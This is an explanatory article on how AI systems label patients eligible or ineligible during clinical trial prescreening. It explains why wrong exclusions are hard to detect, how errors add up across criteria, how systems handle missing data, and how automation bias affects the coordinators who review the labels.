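# AI eligibility labels in clinical trial screening: how research coordinators use them, and when a person should review an exclusion

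## How patients are screened for clinical trials

A clinical trial tests a drug, device or other intervention on people who meet a list of eligibility criteria. The list is part of the trial's protocol, the document that sets out how researchers run the trial. Inclusion criteria are conditions a patient must meet, such as a confirmed diagnosis or an age between 18 and 80. Exclusion criteria are conditions that bar a patient, such as a recent heart attack. A patient is eligible only if they meet every inclusion criterion and no exclusion criterion.

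Finding such patients is slow, and hospitals and research sites now use AI systems for part of the work. These systems read medical records and label each patient eligible or ineligible for a given trial. The label usually goes to a research coordinator, who finds, screens and follows participants for the investigator responsible for the trial at that site. Whether the coordinator should act on an "ineligible" label or have someone check it depends largely on when in the screening process it arrives.

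*Real-world validation of a multimodal LLM-powered pipeline* (Callies, Bodinier and colleagues, 2025) cites a count showing that the median number of eligibility criteria per trial rose from 31 in 2001–2005 to 49 in 2016–2020. Many criteria recur from trial to trial. The five staff members interviewed for *Applied Practice and Possible Leverage Points for Information Technology Support* estimated that roughly 70% of criteria are standard.

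### One patient, from record to enrolment

For example, a 67-year-old woman with pancreatic cancer might be considered for a phase I trial, the earliest stage of testing a new cancer drug in patients. *TrialTriage, a Semiautonomous Prescreening Workflow for Resolving Ambiguity* (Kern, 2026) presents a seven-criterion protocol for a hypothetical trial of this kind. The protocol requires a pathologist's confirmation of the cancer within the previous six months, an age of 18 to 80, and a score of 0 or 1 on a scale of daily functioning that runs from 0 (fully active) to 4 (confined to bed or chair). The other four criteria are upper limits on blood values that reflect liver and kidney function.

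The first stage is prescreening, a check of existing records against the main criteria before anyone contacts the patient. For example, a coordinator opens a woman's record and finds a pathology report from four months ago, a clinic note with a functioning score of 1, and liver values within the limits. The record has no recent result for creatinine, a measure of kidney function. Nothing in the record rules her out, but it doesn't confirm that she is eligible, so the coordinator asks her oncologist.

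The coordinator can't order a missing test solely for the trial until the patient consents. Under the US rules described in NIH's *Screening for Research Studies*, an ethics board may allow researchers to read medical records, scans and pathology reports without the patient's consent, but not to draw new blood. FDA's *Screening Tests Prior to Study Enrollment* (1998) likewise states that the patient must consent before any clinical procedure done only to determine eligibility, including being taken off a medicine. Prescreening therefore relies on information already recorded during ordinary care.

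If the woman still looks suitable, a member of the research team explains the trial to her, and she decides whether to sign the consent form. After she consents, formal screening uses tests and examinations to settle whether she is eligible. In a phase I cancer trial, these include a physical examination, blood tests and scans. If she meets every criterion, she enrols. If her bilirubin, a measure of liver function, has risen past the limit since her last clinic visit, she becomes a "screen failure". Screen failures are expensive and, according to the studies Kern cites, happen to about a quarter of the patients who reach formal screening. The coordinator made no mistake in this example, because the earlier record showed her bilirubin within the limit.

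Coordinators at a US Department of Veterans Affairs cancer center in Connecticut followed the same process on a large scale. *Implementation of a Universal Prescreening Protocol to Increase Recruitment* (Xiang, Roy and colleagues, 2022) describes how they collected names from a system that tracks suspicious scans, from the lists for meetings where specialists discuss tumors, and from clinic schedules. They typed each patient's details and the key criteria into a database, which returned the open studies that might fit. The team then alerted the patient's oncologist several days before the next appointment, to leave time for fuller screening and a proper consent discussion.

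Between March 2017 and December 2020 the coordinators prescreened 1,518 patients with lung nodules or with suspected or confirmed lung cancer. They found 359 ineligible and 38 deceased, which left 1,121 possible candidates. Of these, 482 were fully eligible for a study that was then enrolling, and the team kept the other 639 on a waitlist. Of the 482 eligible patients, 379 joined a study, but only 86 entered a study of a treatment. Most of the other participants joined diagnostic studies, which demanded less of them, so a drug trial would probably enroll a much smaller share of the patients it screens.

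### Who decides, and how long it takes

Coordinators prescreen patients alongside many other duties. *Reimagining the Clinical Research Coordinator in the Age of AI* (Arakaki, Brathwaite and colleagues, 2026) lists recruitment, consent, data entry, adverse event reports and logistics, often across several studies at once. Coordinators judge eligibility by interviewing patients, reviewing records and talking with physicians and nurses, according to the US government's occupational profile, My Next Move's *Clinical Research Coordinators*.

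*E6(R3) Good Clinical Practice (GCP)*, which FDA issued as US guidance in 2025, is the current version of the international standard written by the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH). It lets an investigator delegate trial activities, including the consent discussion, but the investigator keeps ultimate responsibility for them, and a qualified physician must be responsible for the trial's medical decisions. In practice, the coordinator gathers the evidence and recommends whether a patient should enter the trial, and the investigator makes the decision.

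That division is clearest for patients who move forward. ICH asks investigators to match their oversight to the importance of the data and the risk to participants. A patient whom the coordinator drops at prescreening never becomes a participant, so they run no risk from the trial drug. Investigators may therefore look closely at the people about to enrol and seldom at those a coordinator has set aside, though this is inferred from the guideline, not measured.

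Estimates of the time needed to screen each chart range from about two minutes to 50 minutes. In one of the children's cancer studies in *Recruitment principles and strategies for supportive care research in pediatric oncology*, research nurses screened an average of 25 patients in 56 minutes a day, or just over two minutes each. Syed, Hamidi and colleagues (2026), in *Translating evidence into practice*, report about 20 minutes per patient for a trial at a Texas university hospital, based on the coordinator's own estimate. The highest estimate, 50 minutes, is for large, late-stage (phase III) trials. Callies and colleagues take it from Penberthy, Dahman and colleagues (2012), *Effort required in eligibility screening for clinical trials*. Penberthy's team logged staff time on each eligibility assessment and estimated that screening cost $129 to $336 per enrolled patient, most of which trial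 contracts did not cover.

The spread makes sense because studies can mean different things by a finished chart. A coordinator can notice in two minutes that a patient has the wrong diagnosis, but confirming 49 criteria for a patient who might enrol takes far longer. This variation also makes claims about time saved hard to interpret. Callies and colleagues, most of whom work for Inato, the company behind the tool they tested, found that users took 9 minutes on average (median 5.5) to review a patient with the AI's assessments in front of them. They compared this with the 50 minutes from 2012, but the two figures come from different sites and different trials, more than a decade apart.

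*A Real-Time Automated Patient Screening System for Clinical Trials Eligibility* reports a smaller effect from a direct comparison in an emergency department, where observers timed coordinators' activities throughout the day. Coordinators spent 38.5% of their time on electronic screening without an automated tool and 25.6% with one, a reduction of about a third.

### Gatekeeper criteria

Coordinators reduce the work of screening by first checking the criteria that most often exclude patients. *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Study Matching* (Goodwin and colleagues, 2025) reports on focus groups in which eight research coordinators at the Medical University of South Carolina described these as "gatekeeper" criteria. Each coordinator attended one session, watched a demonstration of a prototype AI matching tool and answered structured questions. A patient who fails a gatekeeper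 criterion needs no further review, so the coordinator can spend the time on the smaller group that remains.

A gatekeeper check can save a lot of time. Suppose, for illustration, that the check takes 2 minutes per patient and rules out 600 of 1,000 patients, and that a full review of each remaining chart takes another 20 minutes. Screening would take about 167 hours, compared with 333 hours if every patient got a full review. At the Connecticut center, an earlier cancer accounted for 91 of the 359 exclusions, so checking for one first would make sense there.

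A coordinator who stops at the first failed criterion never sees the rest of the chart, so if they misread a gatekeeper criterion and exclude the patient, nothing later in the review can correct the mistake. This risk also matters for AI labels. Coordinators told Goodwin and colleagues that gatekeeper criteria differ from site to site and may become apparent only after screening for a trial has begun, so they wanted to be able to change a tool's priorities after its introduction.

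Patients who are ineligible at prescreening are often ineligible only on that day's record, because a blood value can recover or a waiting period can run out. The coordinators asked for a "watch list" of patients excluded for reasons that could change, much like the waitlist in Connecticut. Patients who look eligible may also have to wait. A study physician in *Piloting an ICU follow-up clinic* described patients who looked suitable in the electronic record until the team learned from ward staff that another major operation was due the following week. The physician estimated that the team could include about a third of the apparently suitable patients immediately and had to postpone most of the others.

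The reactions of eight people at one hospital to a prototype can show that gatekeeping exists and why coordinators do it, but not how common it is or how often a gatekeeper check goes wrong.

### Where the AI label enters

An AI system assigns its eligibility label at prescreening, after reading the notes, test results and reports that the coordinator would otherwise read. Like the coordinator, it has no results from trial-specific tests, because those tests have not yet been done. *Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Clinical Trial Operations* ranks recruitment and eligibility assessment as the most mature use of AI in running trials, but cautions that nobody has yet shown that the time savings from user tests carry over into routine site work.

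An eligibility label can be criterion-level, covering a single condition such as whether the patient's creatinine is under the limit, or patient-level, covering whether the patient meets the full list of criteria. The tool that Callies and colleagues tested labels each criterion as eligible, not eligible or insufficient information, and a human user then files the patient under "To screen" or "Not eligible". Kern's system sorts the patients themselves into eligible, not eligible and ambiguous. Either kind of system may abstain, which means it gives no answer and passes the question to a person.

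Accuracy on single criteria can overstate accuracy on patients, because failing any one criterion is enough for a patient to be labeled "ineligible". *The potential of artificial intelligence in clinical trials* reports that RECTIFIER, a system that screened patients for a heart failure trial, was right 97.9% to 100% of the time on each of 13 criteria, compared with 91.7% to 100% for trained study staff. If a system wrongly fails an eligible patient on 2% of criteria, and each error is independent of the others, the chance of at least one wrong failure is 23% over 13 criteria (1 − 0.98¹³) and 63% over 49. Actual rates should be lower, because real errors tend to cluster in the same difficult records and a system that can answer "insufficient information" will make fewer of them. The risk of wrongly excluding an eligible patient still rises with the number of criteria.

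Softer rules for combining the criteria don't easily solve this. Callies and colleagues tried basing the patient-level answer on the number or percentage of failed criteria, and found no version that kept enough eligible patients without letting through too many ineligible ones. The deciding criterion, the one whose failure produced the label "ineligible", is therefore important. A coordinator who can see it can go straight to the relevant page of the record instead of searching the whole chart for the reason.

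If a patient is wrongly labelled eligible, the coordinator's own reading of the chart, the consent discussion or formal screening may still expose the mistake, but the process stops for a patient labelled ineligible unless somebody opens the chart anyway.

### Four outcomes and three error rates

Relias Media's *Screening Tests to Determine Study Eligibility Are Not Foolproof*, which reports on the work of the ethicist David Wendler, says that all screening tests turn away some eligible people and admit some ineligible ones. An AI label can make both mistakes, so it has four possible outcomes. In a right inclusion, an eligible patient is labelled eligible, and in a right exclusion, an ineligible patient is labelled ineligible. In a wrong exclusion, or false negative, an eligible patient is labelled ineligible. In a wrong inclusion, or false positive, an ineligible patient is labelled eligible.

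Suppose a system labels 1,000 patients, of whom 100 are in fact eligible.

| | Eligible in fact | Ineligible in fact | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled eligible | 80 right inclusions | 45 wrong inclusions | 125 |
| Labelled ineligible | 20 wrong exclusions | 855 right exclusions | 875 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of eligible patients whom the system labels eligible, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Specificity is the share of ineligible patients whom it labels ineligible, here 855 of 900, or 95%. The false omission rate is the share of patients labelled ineligible who are actually eligible, here 20 of 875, or 2.3%.

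The same 20 wrongly excluded patients account for both the miss rate of 20% and the false omission rate of 2.3%. The trial loses a fifth of the patients who could have joined, yet a coordinator who reads through the exclusions will find that about 43 of every 44 charts confirm the label. Overall accuracy hides the problem almost entirely. This system is right for 935 patients in 1,000, but one that labelled everybody ineligible would be right for 900 and would never find a participant.

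The false omission rate also depends on who is in the pool. Write *p* for the share of patients who are eligible, *Se* for sensitivity and *Sp* for specificity:

false omission rate = *p*(1 − *Se*) / [*p*(1 − *Se*) + (1 − *p*)*Sp*]

With *p* at 10%, the false omission rate is 2.3%, as above. If a coordinator runs the same system only on a specialist's clinic list, where 30% of patients are eligible, and sensitivity and specificity stay the same, the rate rises to 8.3%, or 60 wrong exclusions among 725. The coordinators Goodwin and colleagues describe search this way, by a particular doctor's panel or a particular ward's patients. A false omission rate measured in one pool of patients therefore doesn't reliably predict the rate in another.

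The invented figures are fairly close to real ones. Syed and colleagues tested their system on 149 patients. It correctly included 9, wrongly excluded 2, wrongly included 3 and correctly excluded 135. This gives a sensitivity of 82%, a specificity of 98% and a false omission rate of 1.5%. Because only 11 of the patients were eligible, the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 52% to 95%, so the system might miss anywhere from 5% to 48% of eligible patients.

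In that study, "eligible in fact" means judged eligible from the patient's record. Two reviewers independently checked each patient against the protocol, and the principal investigator, who had treated all 149, settled their disagreements. This is a rigorous way to assess eligibility from records, but it comes before formal screening, so some patients judged eligible could still be excluded by a later blood test.

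## How an AI system reaches the label "ineligible", and how it goes wrong

Most of these systems reach an eligibility label in four steps. They split the trial protocol into separate criteria, find the relevant passages in the patient's record, use those passages to judge whether the patient meets each criterion, and combine the judgements into one label. A mistake at any step can exclude an eligible patient, and a coordinator who sees only the final label can't tell where the mistake happened.

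### From protocol to label

Trial registries list eligibility criteria as a block of free text, so the system first has to split it into separate criteria. Callies and colleagues give the text to a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and instruct it to keep any nested condition together as one criterion. Suppose a protocol bars patients who have had another cancer, unless it was cured more than five years ago. If the system separates the exception from the rule, even patients whose other cancer was cured more than five years ago fail the criterion.

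The pipeline also writes one broad "relevance criterion" for each trial, usually its main disease, to rule out obviously unsuitable patients without running the full check. A search picks the single page of the patient's record that best matches this criterion, and a model decides from that page alone whether to continue. This automated gatekeeper check has the same risk as the coordinators' version. If the search picks a poor page, the system can drop the patient before judging any of the protocol's own criteria.

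The system then has to find the evidence in the remaining patients' files. In Callies and colleagues' test, these files averaged 28 pages, and one in ten had 73 pages or more. Searching for the best-matching pages and reading only those cost about $0.09 per criterion, compared with $0.15 for reading all of a patient's notes. But on a public test set of 288 diabetic patients, none of the search settings did as well as reading everything. *Reasoning-Guided Retrieval Improves Oncology Trial Eligibility Matching From Clinical Notes* (Shetye, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2026) describes the same weakness of searching in cancer records, where the evidence for one decision is often scattered across many notes. Some pages are also hard for software to read because they contain tables, graphs, images or handwriting, which Callies and colleagues found on 46% of a sample of 1,000 pages.

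The model then judges each criterion as met, not met or unknown. "Met" supports eligibility for an inclusion criterion, but for an exclusion criterion it means that the patient has the disqualifying condition. In the real-world part of Callies and colleagues' test, which used OpenAI's o1 model, more than 80% of the mislabelled criteria counted against the patient. When the system judged that a patient met an exclusion criterion, the reference answer matched only 59% of the time. When it judged that a patient passed a criterion, the reference answer almost always matched. However, the reference answers came from the staff who used the tool, so if a staff member was cautious about ruling someone out, that caution would be counted as a system error.

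Systems differ most in the last step. Some follow the protocol strictly and label a patient ineligible if they fail one criterion. Others compute a score and apply a cut-off. *Towards AI-Assisted Clinical Trial Matching* (Fang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested TrialGPT 2.0 at several US centers. The system scores each patient-trial pair from 0 to 100 and labels anything below 80 a "low fit". A cut-off can exclude eligible patients who score just below it. Syed and colleagues' system missed two eligible patients who both scored about 1.7, when the required score was 2.

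A third approach uses the language model only to extract facts, and leaves the decision to an ordinary program with fixed rules. *Locally deployed large language model for real‐world lecanemab eligibility pre‐screening* reports 94% accuracy for this design on 99 reports from German memory clinics, compared with 80% when a rule-based program also extracted the facts. That study assessed eligibility for an Alzheimer's drug, not for a trial. CancerNetwork's commentary *Closing the Trial Access Gap* (2026) describes a similar system for cancer trials, which Loaiza-Bonilla and colleagues tested on 3,804 patients over 12 months, with a sensitivity of about 84%. The fixed rules seem to account for little of that system's advantage over plain prompting of GPT-4, although the commentary credits them with much of it. On a combined measure of sensitivity and precision, plain prompting scored 0.47, the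 full system 0.82, and the system without the structured database that holds the rules 0.79. Fixed rules prevent the model from confusing "and" with "or", but they don't correct facts it extracted wrongly.

### How errors on single criteria add up

The losses worked out earlier for 13 and 49 criteria come from a general formula for the strict rule. If there are *n* criteria, and each carries an independent chance *e* of wrong failure, then:

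chance of wrong exclusion = 1 − (1 − *e*)ⁿ

A system that wrongly fails eligible patients on 1% of criteria will exclude 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 18%, of them from a trial with 20 criteria, if its errors are independent. To keep 95% of eligible patients in a trial with 49 criteria, it could wrongly fail them on each criterion only about once in a thousand times.

Some criteria may be harder to assess than others. If nineteen criteria each have a 0.1% error rate and one has a 15% rate, the system loses 17% of eligible patients, almost the same as with twenty criteria at 1%. A site could then recover most of the lost patients by fixing or rechecking that one criterion, which is another reason to record the deciding criterion for each exclusion.

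Clustering can make the total much lower. Suppose the system makes all its mistakes in the 10% of records that are long and badly scanned, where it wrongly fails 10% of the criteria. The average error rate is still 1% per criterion. With 20 criteria, the system wrongly excludes 88% of the eligible patients with bad records and none of the others, for an overall loss of 8.8%. In the extreme case, where the same 1% of patients wrongly fail every criterion, the loss is just 1%. Clustered errors thus cause fewer wrong exclusions, but they repeatedly exclude the same kind of patient. They also make corrections harder, since a coordinator who fixes one wrong criterion in a bad record may find that the patient has wrongly failed another.

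In VJOncology's *Validation of an AI-enabled clinical trial matching solution in cancer patients* (2026), Jai Patel of Atrium Health Wake Forest Baptist in North Carolina presents TRIAGE, a matching system whose results differ widely from what the simple formula predicts. Patel reports that coordinators reviewed 100 patient-trial pairs, with about 18 criteria per pair, and agreed with the system on 93.1% of the 1,770 criterion judgements. If every disagreement were a case of TRIAGE wrongly marking a criterion as failed, independently of its other errors, it would keep only 28% of eligible patients, but its measured sensitivity was 78.3%. In some disagreements the system was presumably too lenient, and others probably clustered in the same records. TRIAGE also applies a cut-off to an overall score, so one failed criterion may not exclude a patient. A second review of 25 disagreements favored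 TRIAGE over the coordinators in 10.

In other tests the formula fits better. *AI-Driven Patient Screening for Clinical Trials in Pancreatic Cancer* (Claessens, Simon and colleagues, 2026) reports on PANCR-AI, a study that ran three language models on 341 patient-trial pairs at a French cancer center, with an average of about 15 criteria per pair. GPT-4.5 recognized 83.9% of the eligible pairs, which is what an independent error rate of 1.2% per criterion would produce. At the low end, Callies and colleagues cite a 2023 study by den Hamer and colleagues in which a model with 72% accuracy on single criteria found only half of the eligible patients.

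### When the record doesn't settle a criterion

Records often lack the information needed to judge a criterion, so the system needs a rule for those cases. For example, a woman with advanced breast cancer might be screened for a trial that requires a mutation in the PIK3CA gene. Her tumor has the mutation and she meets every other criterion, but another hospital did the test and its report never reached the record that the AI system reads.

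If the system counts a missing fact as a failure, it labels the patient ineligible. The stated reason might be "no PIK3CA mutation documented", which a busy coordinator could read as a negative test result. If the system counts the fact as unknown, she stays in consideration, and somebody has to ask her oncologist for the report. If it assumes she meets the criterion, it labels her eligible and leaves the gap to be found at formal screening.

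Suppose 100 women have the same gap in their records and 40 of them carry the mutation (an invented figure). If the system counts the gap as a failure, it wrongly excludes those 40, and if it assumes that all the women carry the mutation, it wrongly includes the other 60. Counting the gap as unknown avoids both errors, but someone then has to look for 100 test results, because a new test for the trial has to wait for consent.

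Some systems follow a fourth rule and assume that anything undocumented is absent. This affects the two kinds of criteria differently:

| How the system treats a missing fact | Inclusion criterion: has a PIK3CA mutation | Exclusion criterion: has had a stroke |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure | Patient fails | Patient fails |
| As absent | Patient fails | Patient passes |
| As unknown | A person must find out | A person must find out |
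| In the patient's favor | Patient passes | Patient passes |

If a patient's record doesn't mention a stroke, it is often sensible to assume there wasn't one, because a doctor would normally have written it down. The same assumption makes much less sense for a mutation, because the patient may never have been tested for it. A single rule for missing facts will therefore be wrong for some criteria, and a site would do better to set a rule for each criterion.

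Developers have chosen different rules for handling missing information. *Toward an AI Reasoning-Enabled System for Patient-Clinical Trial Matching* (2025) describes a system that has a separate verdict, "Need More Information", and suggests follow-up tests. In TrialGPT 2.0, a missing fact that staff could normally obtain during screening lowers the system's stated confidence but doesn't by itself make the patient ineligible. Claessens and colleagues resolved every gap in the patient's favor, for both the models and the human reviewers. They also dropped criteria that their source documents never covered, such as life expectancy and contraception. Their results therefore show how well the models read what doctors had written down, but show little about how many patients a site would lose through gaps in the record.

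An "unknown" option helps only if the model uses it. *Can JEV Support Clinical Trial Criteria Assessment?* (He, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with questions about real hospital notes, including 142 that the notes couldn't answer. Qwen 3.8 Flash, a 2026 language model, gave a definite answer to 128 of the 142, even though its instructions offered "insufficient" as a choice. Most of these answers were "not met", which would exclude the patient if the question were an inclusion criterion. JEV, a model that picks from fixed options instead of generating text, gave a definite answer to 61 or 62, depending on whether it received the questions together or one at a time.

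Letting Qwen reason at length before answering brought no clear improvement. On one of the three data sets, it produced one more correct answer overall but five fewer correct answers of "insufficient". JEV was sometimes too cautious. On a set of mostly synthetic patient summaries, it answered "insufficient" for 80 of 495 conditions that the summaries had enough information to decide, compared with 25 for Qwen. Each of these answers would send a person looking for information that was already in the summary.

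People make this mistake too. When Kern had reviewers classify 30 synthetic patients, one reviewer marked a patient "not eligible" because the blood results didn't include bilirubin, when the correct answer was "ambiguous". But that was one of only five errors in 150 classifications, and no reviewer ruled out a patient whose record showed they were eligible.

Missing data accounted for 28% of the errors in Loaiza-Bonilla and colleagues' study, according to CancerNetwork, and often led to wrong exclusions. The system performed about 7 points worse for Black patients than for white patients on the combined measure, which Loaiza-Bonilla and colleagues attributed mainly to fragmented care histories and missing data. A rule that treats missing data as a failure to meet a criterion would most affect patients who have moved between hospitals.

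### Negation, old notes and changing values

A system can also find the right passage and misread it. In an example from He and colleagues, a note listed several symptoms, including chest pain, under a statement that the patient denied having them. Qwen answered that the patient had chest pain. In another record, a platelet count was abnormal, but a later note called the result resolved and probably a mistake. When asked whether the patient had a bleeding tendency or blood disorder, this time JEV got it wrong and Qwen got it right. If either question had been an exclusion criterion, the error would have ruled out the patient. The researchers picked these cases by hand, so the cases don't show how common such errors are.

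As the platelet example shows, the system must check whether a later note withdrew a statement it finds in the record. TrialGPT 2.0 made a similar mistake at a real meeting of cancer specialists. It excluded a patient from a trial for untreated patients because the record showed earlier chemotherapy. The doctors knew that the patient had received that chemotherapy when the lung tumor was mistaken for the spread of a different cancer, so the lung tumor was effectively untreated. They kept the trial on the patient's list.

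Other facts were true when the doctor recorded them but have changed since. For example, a man with pancreatic cancer might have a bilirubin of three times the limit on 3 March because the tumor is blocking his bile duct. A doctor places a stent to open the duct, and by 14 April his bilirubin is normal. If the search step returns the page from March, the system labels him ineligible based on the old value. OncoDaily's *A Unified Framework for Pre-Screening and Screening Tools in Oncology Clinical Trials* (2026) lists disease progression, laboratory values, new scans, side effects and biomarker results among the things that can quickly change a cancer patient's eligibility. It adds that doctors often need to decide on enrolment within about two weeks. An "ineligible" label based on a blood test should include the date of the test, so that a coordinator can see when it needs repeating.

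Several designs handle time poorly. Syed and colleagues acknowledge that their system, which scores each clinic visit separately and then combines the scores, doesn't capture how one visit relates to the next. Callies and colleagues give their model the current date and instruct it to take particular care with time periods, because older models had trouble with dates and simple comparisons. In one of their examples, GPT-4o wrongly placed a lung function of 82% between 40% and 80%.

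Studies disagree about how often timing causes errors. It was the largest source of error in Loaiza-Bonilla and colleagues' study, at 32%, ahead of missing data and of ambiguity and negation (18%). Claessens and colleagues' models made no errors in calculating the time between an event and the tumor board, the meeting where specialists discuss a patient's treatment, but they struggled with recent conditions that had since resolved. The source documents probably explain much of the difference. Claessens's French models used a short summary that doctors had prepared for the meeting, while Loaiza-Bonilla's American system processed 157,367 pages of notes, scans and faxes. A hospital that plans to run a system on raw records should expect results closer to the American ones.

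### How many eligible patients the systems miss

*Artificial intelligence in clinical trial participant recruitment and retention* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the broadest estimate of sensitivity, pooling results from studies published between January 2018 and June 2024. *Evaluating the potential of ChatGPT for patient identification* (Krückel, Fasching and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the weakest results, from a test that gave ChatGPT-4.0 the details of 124 patients at a German breast cancer clinic and six invented trial protocols. The table compares these with the three other evaluations that give the most detail on sensitivity for whole patients or patient-trial pairs.

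| Evaluation | Design | Model | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues (2026) | Meta-analysis, studies from 2018 to June 2024 | Mostly earlier machine learning | 91% for screening patients, 70% for finding groups of candidates |
| Krückel and colleagues (2025) | 124 patients from January 2024, six invented protocols | ChatGPT-4.0 | 0% to 100%, depending on the protocol |
| Claessens and colleagues (2026) | Retrospective, 341 pairs from 2018 to 2023 | GPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Mistral-7B | 83.9%, 83.3%, 92.2% |
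| Patel (2026) | Retrospective, 820 test pairs, records up to April 2025 | TRIAGE | 78.3% at the preset cut-off, 98.7% at a lower one |
| Fang and colleagues (2026) | Retrospective, 900 pairs at the US National Cancer Institute | TrialGPT 2.0, using GPT-4.1 | 87.3% |

The pooled 91% is a poor guide to what any one site will get. Yin and colleagues found that more than 90% of the variation between results reflected real differences between the studies, such as disease, data and type of tool. They also found signs that weak results had gone unpublished, which would make the average too high. The pooled specificity for screening was 74%, with a confidence interval from 33% to 94%, so even the typical rate of wrong inclusions is unclear. Because the search ended in June 2024, the review mostly covers methods that predate today's language models.

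ChatGPT's scores varied so widely, from 0% to 100%, mainly because so few patients were eligible. The 100% came from a protocol with one eligible patient, and the two scores of 0% came from protocols with two each. Across all six protocols, ChatGPT found 7 of the 20 correct matches, or 35%, which is poor even with a margin of error of roughly 18% to 57%. A build-up of tiny errors can't explain this result, because each protocol had only five criteria and the independent error rate would have to be about 19% per criterion.

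The simplified input may have contributed. It gave each patient's age only as under 55 or not, for example, and left out the details of genetic findings. Four doctors who received the same input also missed patients, and on one protocol their sensitivity ranged from 20% to 60%. Together, however, they found 18 of the 19 eligible patients. ChatGPT-4.0 is now several generations old, so its result is more useful as history than as a forecast of how a current model would perform.

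In PANCR-AI, the three models missed 29, 30 and 14 of the 180 eligible pairs. (These counts are calculated from the published sensitivities because the paper's table appears to have its two error columns swapped.) Mistral-7B, by far the oldest model, missed the fewest. Claessens and colleagues suggest that its training on French text helped with French records. Because more than half of the pairs were eligible, an "ineligible" label was much less reliable than in a typical search of hospital records. Of the pairs that GPT-4.5 rejected, 16% were eligible.

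In TRIAGE, lowering the cut-off from 0.40 to 0.13 raised sensitivity from 78.3% to 98.7% and cut the false omission rate from 5.2% to 0.3%, while specificity fell only from 98.5% to 97.6%. If this held elsewhere, a site could avoid nearly all wrong exclusions by lowering its cut-off, and only slightly more ineligible patients would be labelled eligible. But Patel's team had fixed only the 0.40 cut-off in advance, and a cut-off that looks best on one set of patients often does worse on another. A hospital would need to test the lower cut-off on its own records before using it.

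The result for TrialGPT 2.0 also depends on which categories count as eligible. Of 118 eligible pairs, the system put 103 in its top category, which gives the 87.3%. It put 12 in the middle category, "possible match", and 3 in "low fit". A coordinator who looked at both upper categories would miss those 3, or 2.5%. The reference answers may slightly favor the system, because one of the three people who assessed each pair had seen its output.

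Fewer results are available for models released in 2026. Fang and colleagues repeated some of their tests with GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro and found a similar overall pattern of performance. In *TrialJev*, Ibrahim (2026) adapted Qwen3.8-27B, an open model that a hospital can run on its own computers. The adapted model made 6,975 eligibility decisions for synthetic patients and got 81.8% of them right. *Assessment of Zero-Shot Large Language Model (LLM) Assisted Clinical Trial Matching Processes* (Weng, Yalamaddi and colleagues, 2026) reports a sensitivity of 81.1% for matching a single pancreatic cancer patient to trials. Weng and colleagues judged that better instructions and access to information could fix about 73% of the errors.

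The largest and most expensive models of 2026 may well do better than this on negation, dates and arithmetic. But even they can't read a test report that isn't in the patient's record, so the rule for missing facts will matter whichever model a hospital buys.

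## When staff accept a wrong label

A coordinator who spots a wrong label can correct it before it affects the patient. Automation bias makes that less likely. This is the tendency to favor a machine's output over evidence that contradicts it or that nobody has looked for yet. It leads to over-reliance, which means accepting an output that a proper check would have shown to be wrong. Researchers first described the bias in aviation and later found it in people using medical decision software, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of how AI affects clinical reasoning.

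### Following a wrong answer and failing to look

*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (2026) defines two kinds of mistake that automation bias produces. In a commission error, a person follows wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the system didn't prompt them.

For example, an AI system might label a man ineligible because of a heart attack in the past six months, although his cardiologist's letter dates it to 2019. A coordinator who has read the letter and excludes him anyway makes a commission error, while one who never opens the letter because they relied on the label makes an omission error.

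*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017) measured omission and commission errors in an experiment with software that warns of prescribing errors. The software cut errors by 58.8% when it was right and raised them by 86.6% when it was wrong. When it failed to give a warning, participants missed 28.7% more errors than people who had no software. Participants made 13.5% more omission errors than commission errors, but the difference was statistically significant in only one of the three test conditions, in which they were interrupted during a simple task. Prescreening often resembles that condition, since coordinators fit it in among many other duties.

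### Why a wrong exclusion stays hidden

A wrong "ineligible" label can lead to a commission error if the coordinator has the contrary evidence at hand. It is more likely to lead to an omission error, because the coordinator no longer has the usual reason to open the chart. Some sites may use one-sided review, in which people check only the patients the AI labelled eligible, so the coordinator has no chance to disagree with an exclusion.

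Formal screening won't catch the mistake either, because the patient never gets that far. She may never learn that the trial existed, and her oncologist may assume that the research team considered her and had a good reason to exclude her.

Reading only the charts labelled eligible also distorts what coordinators learn about the system. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, the system labelled 125 eligible. A coordinator who reads only those 125 charts would find that 45 of them, more than a third, were wrongly included, and would see no wrong exclusions. They could reasonably conclude that the system is too lenient and that any patient it rejects must be clearly unsuitable. But the 875 excluded patients include 20 who are eligible, and the coordinator never reads their charts. No study seems to have tested whether coordinators reason this way, but the workflow gives them little evidence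 that the system wrongly excludes people.

### Coordinators with and without AI

Parikh, Kolla and colleagues (2026) tested how coordinators work with AI output in a randomized study of cancer prescreening, using 355 charts of patients with colorectal cancer or non-small cell lung cancer. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's copy of the study's registration, *Assessing the Performance of Artificial Intelligence (AI)-Augmented Electronic Health Record*, describes three ways of reading the charts: Mendel's software extracted the relevant facts by itself, staff read the charts without help, or staff read them with the software's list of extracted facts and its ranking of the patients most likely to qualify.

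Ravi Parikh, the oncologist who co-led the study, reports in *How Human-AI Teams Can Transform Clinical Trial Eligibility* that staff were right 76% of the time with AI and 71% without it. The AI helped most with biomarkers, such as tumor mutations, where accuracy was 91% with it and 81% without. It made staff less accurate on performance status, the 0-to-4 score for daily functioning. The software alone did worse than staff alone, according to *Study shows AI can help identify more patients for cancer clinical trials*, an account from Winship Cancer Institute, where Parikh works.

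Both groups of staff took about 37 minutes per chart, although the registered hypothesis was that staff with AI would be faster and at least roughly as accurate. An interim analysis of 74 charts, *Human-AI teams to improve accuracy and timeliness of oncology trial prescreening* (2024), had found that staff were faster with AI, with a median of 34.1 minutes compared with 43.9 without it. Qian (2026) still cites this saving in *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* as one of the few randomized results in the field.

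Parikh's explanation is that staff shifted their time from finding information to checking the AI's work, which may have protected them from over-reliance. That is plausible, but the equal times don't prove it, because staff could also have spent the time searching for facts the software had missed.

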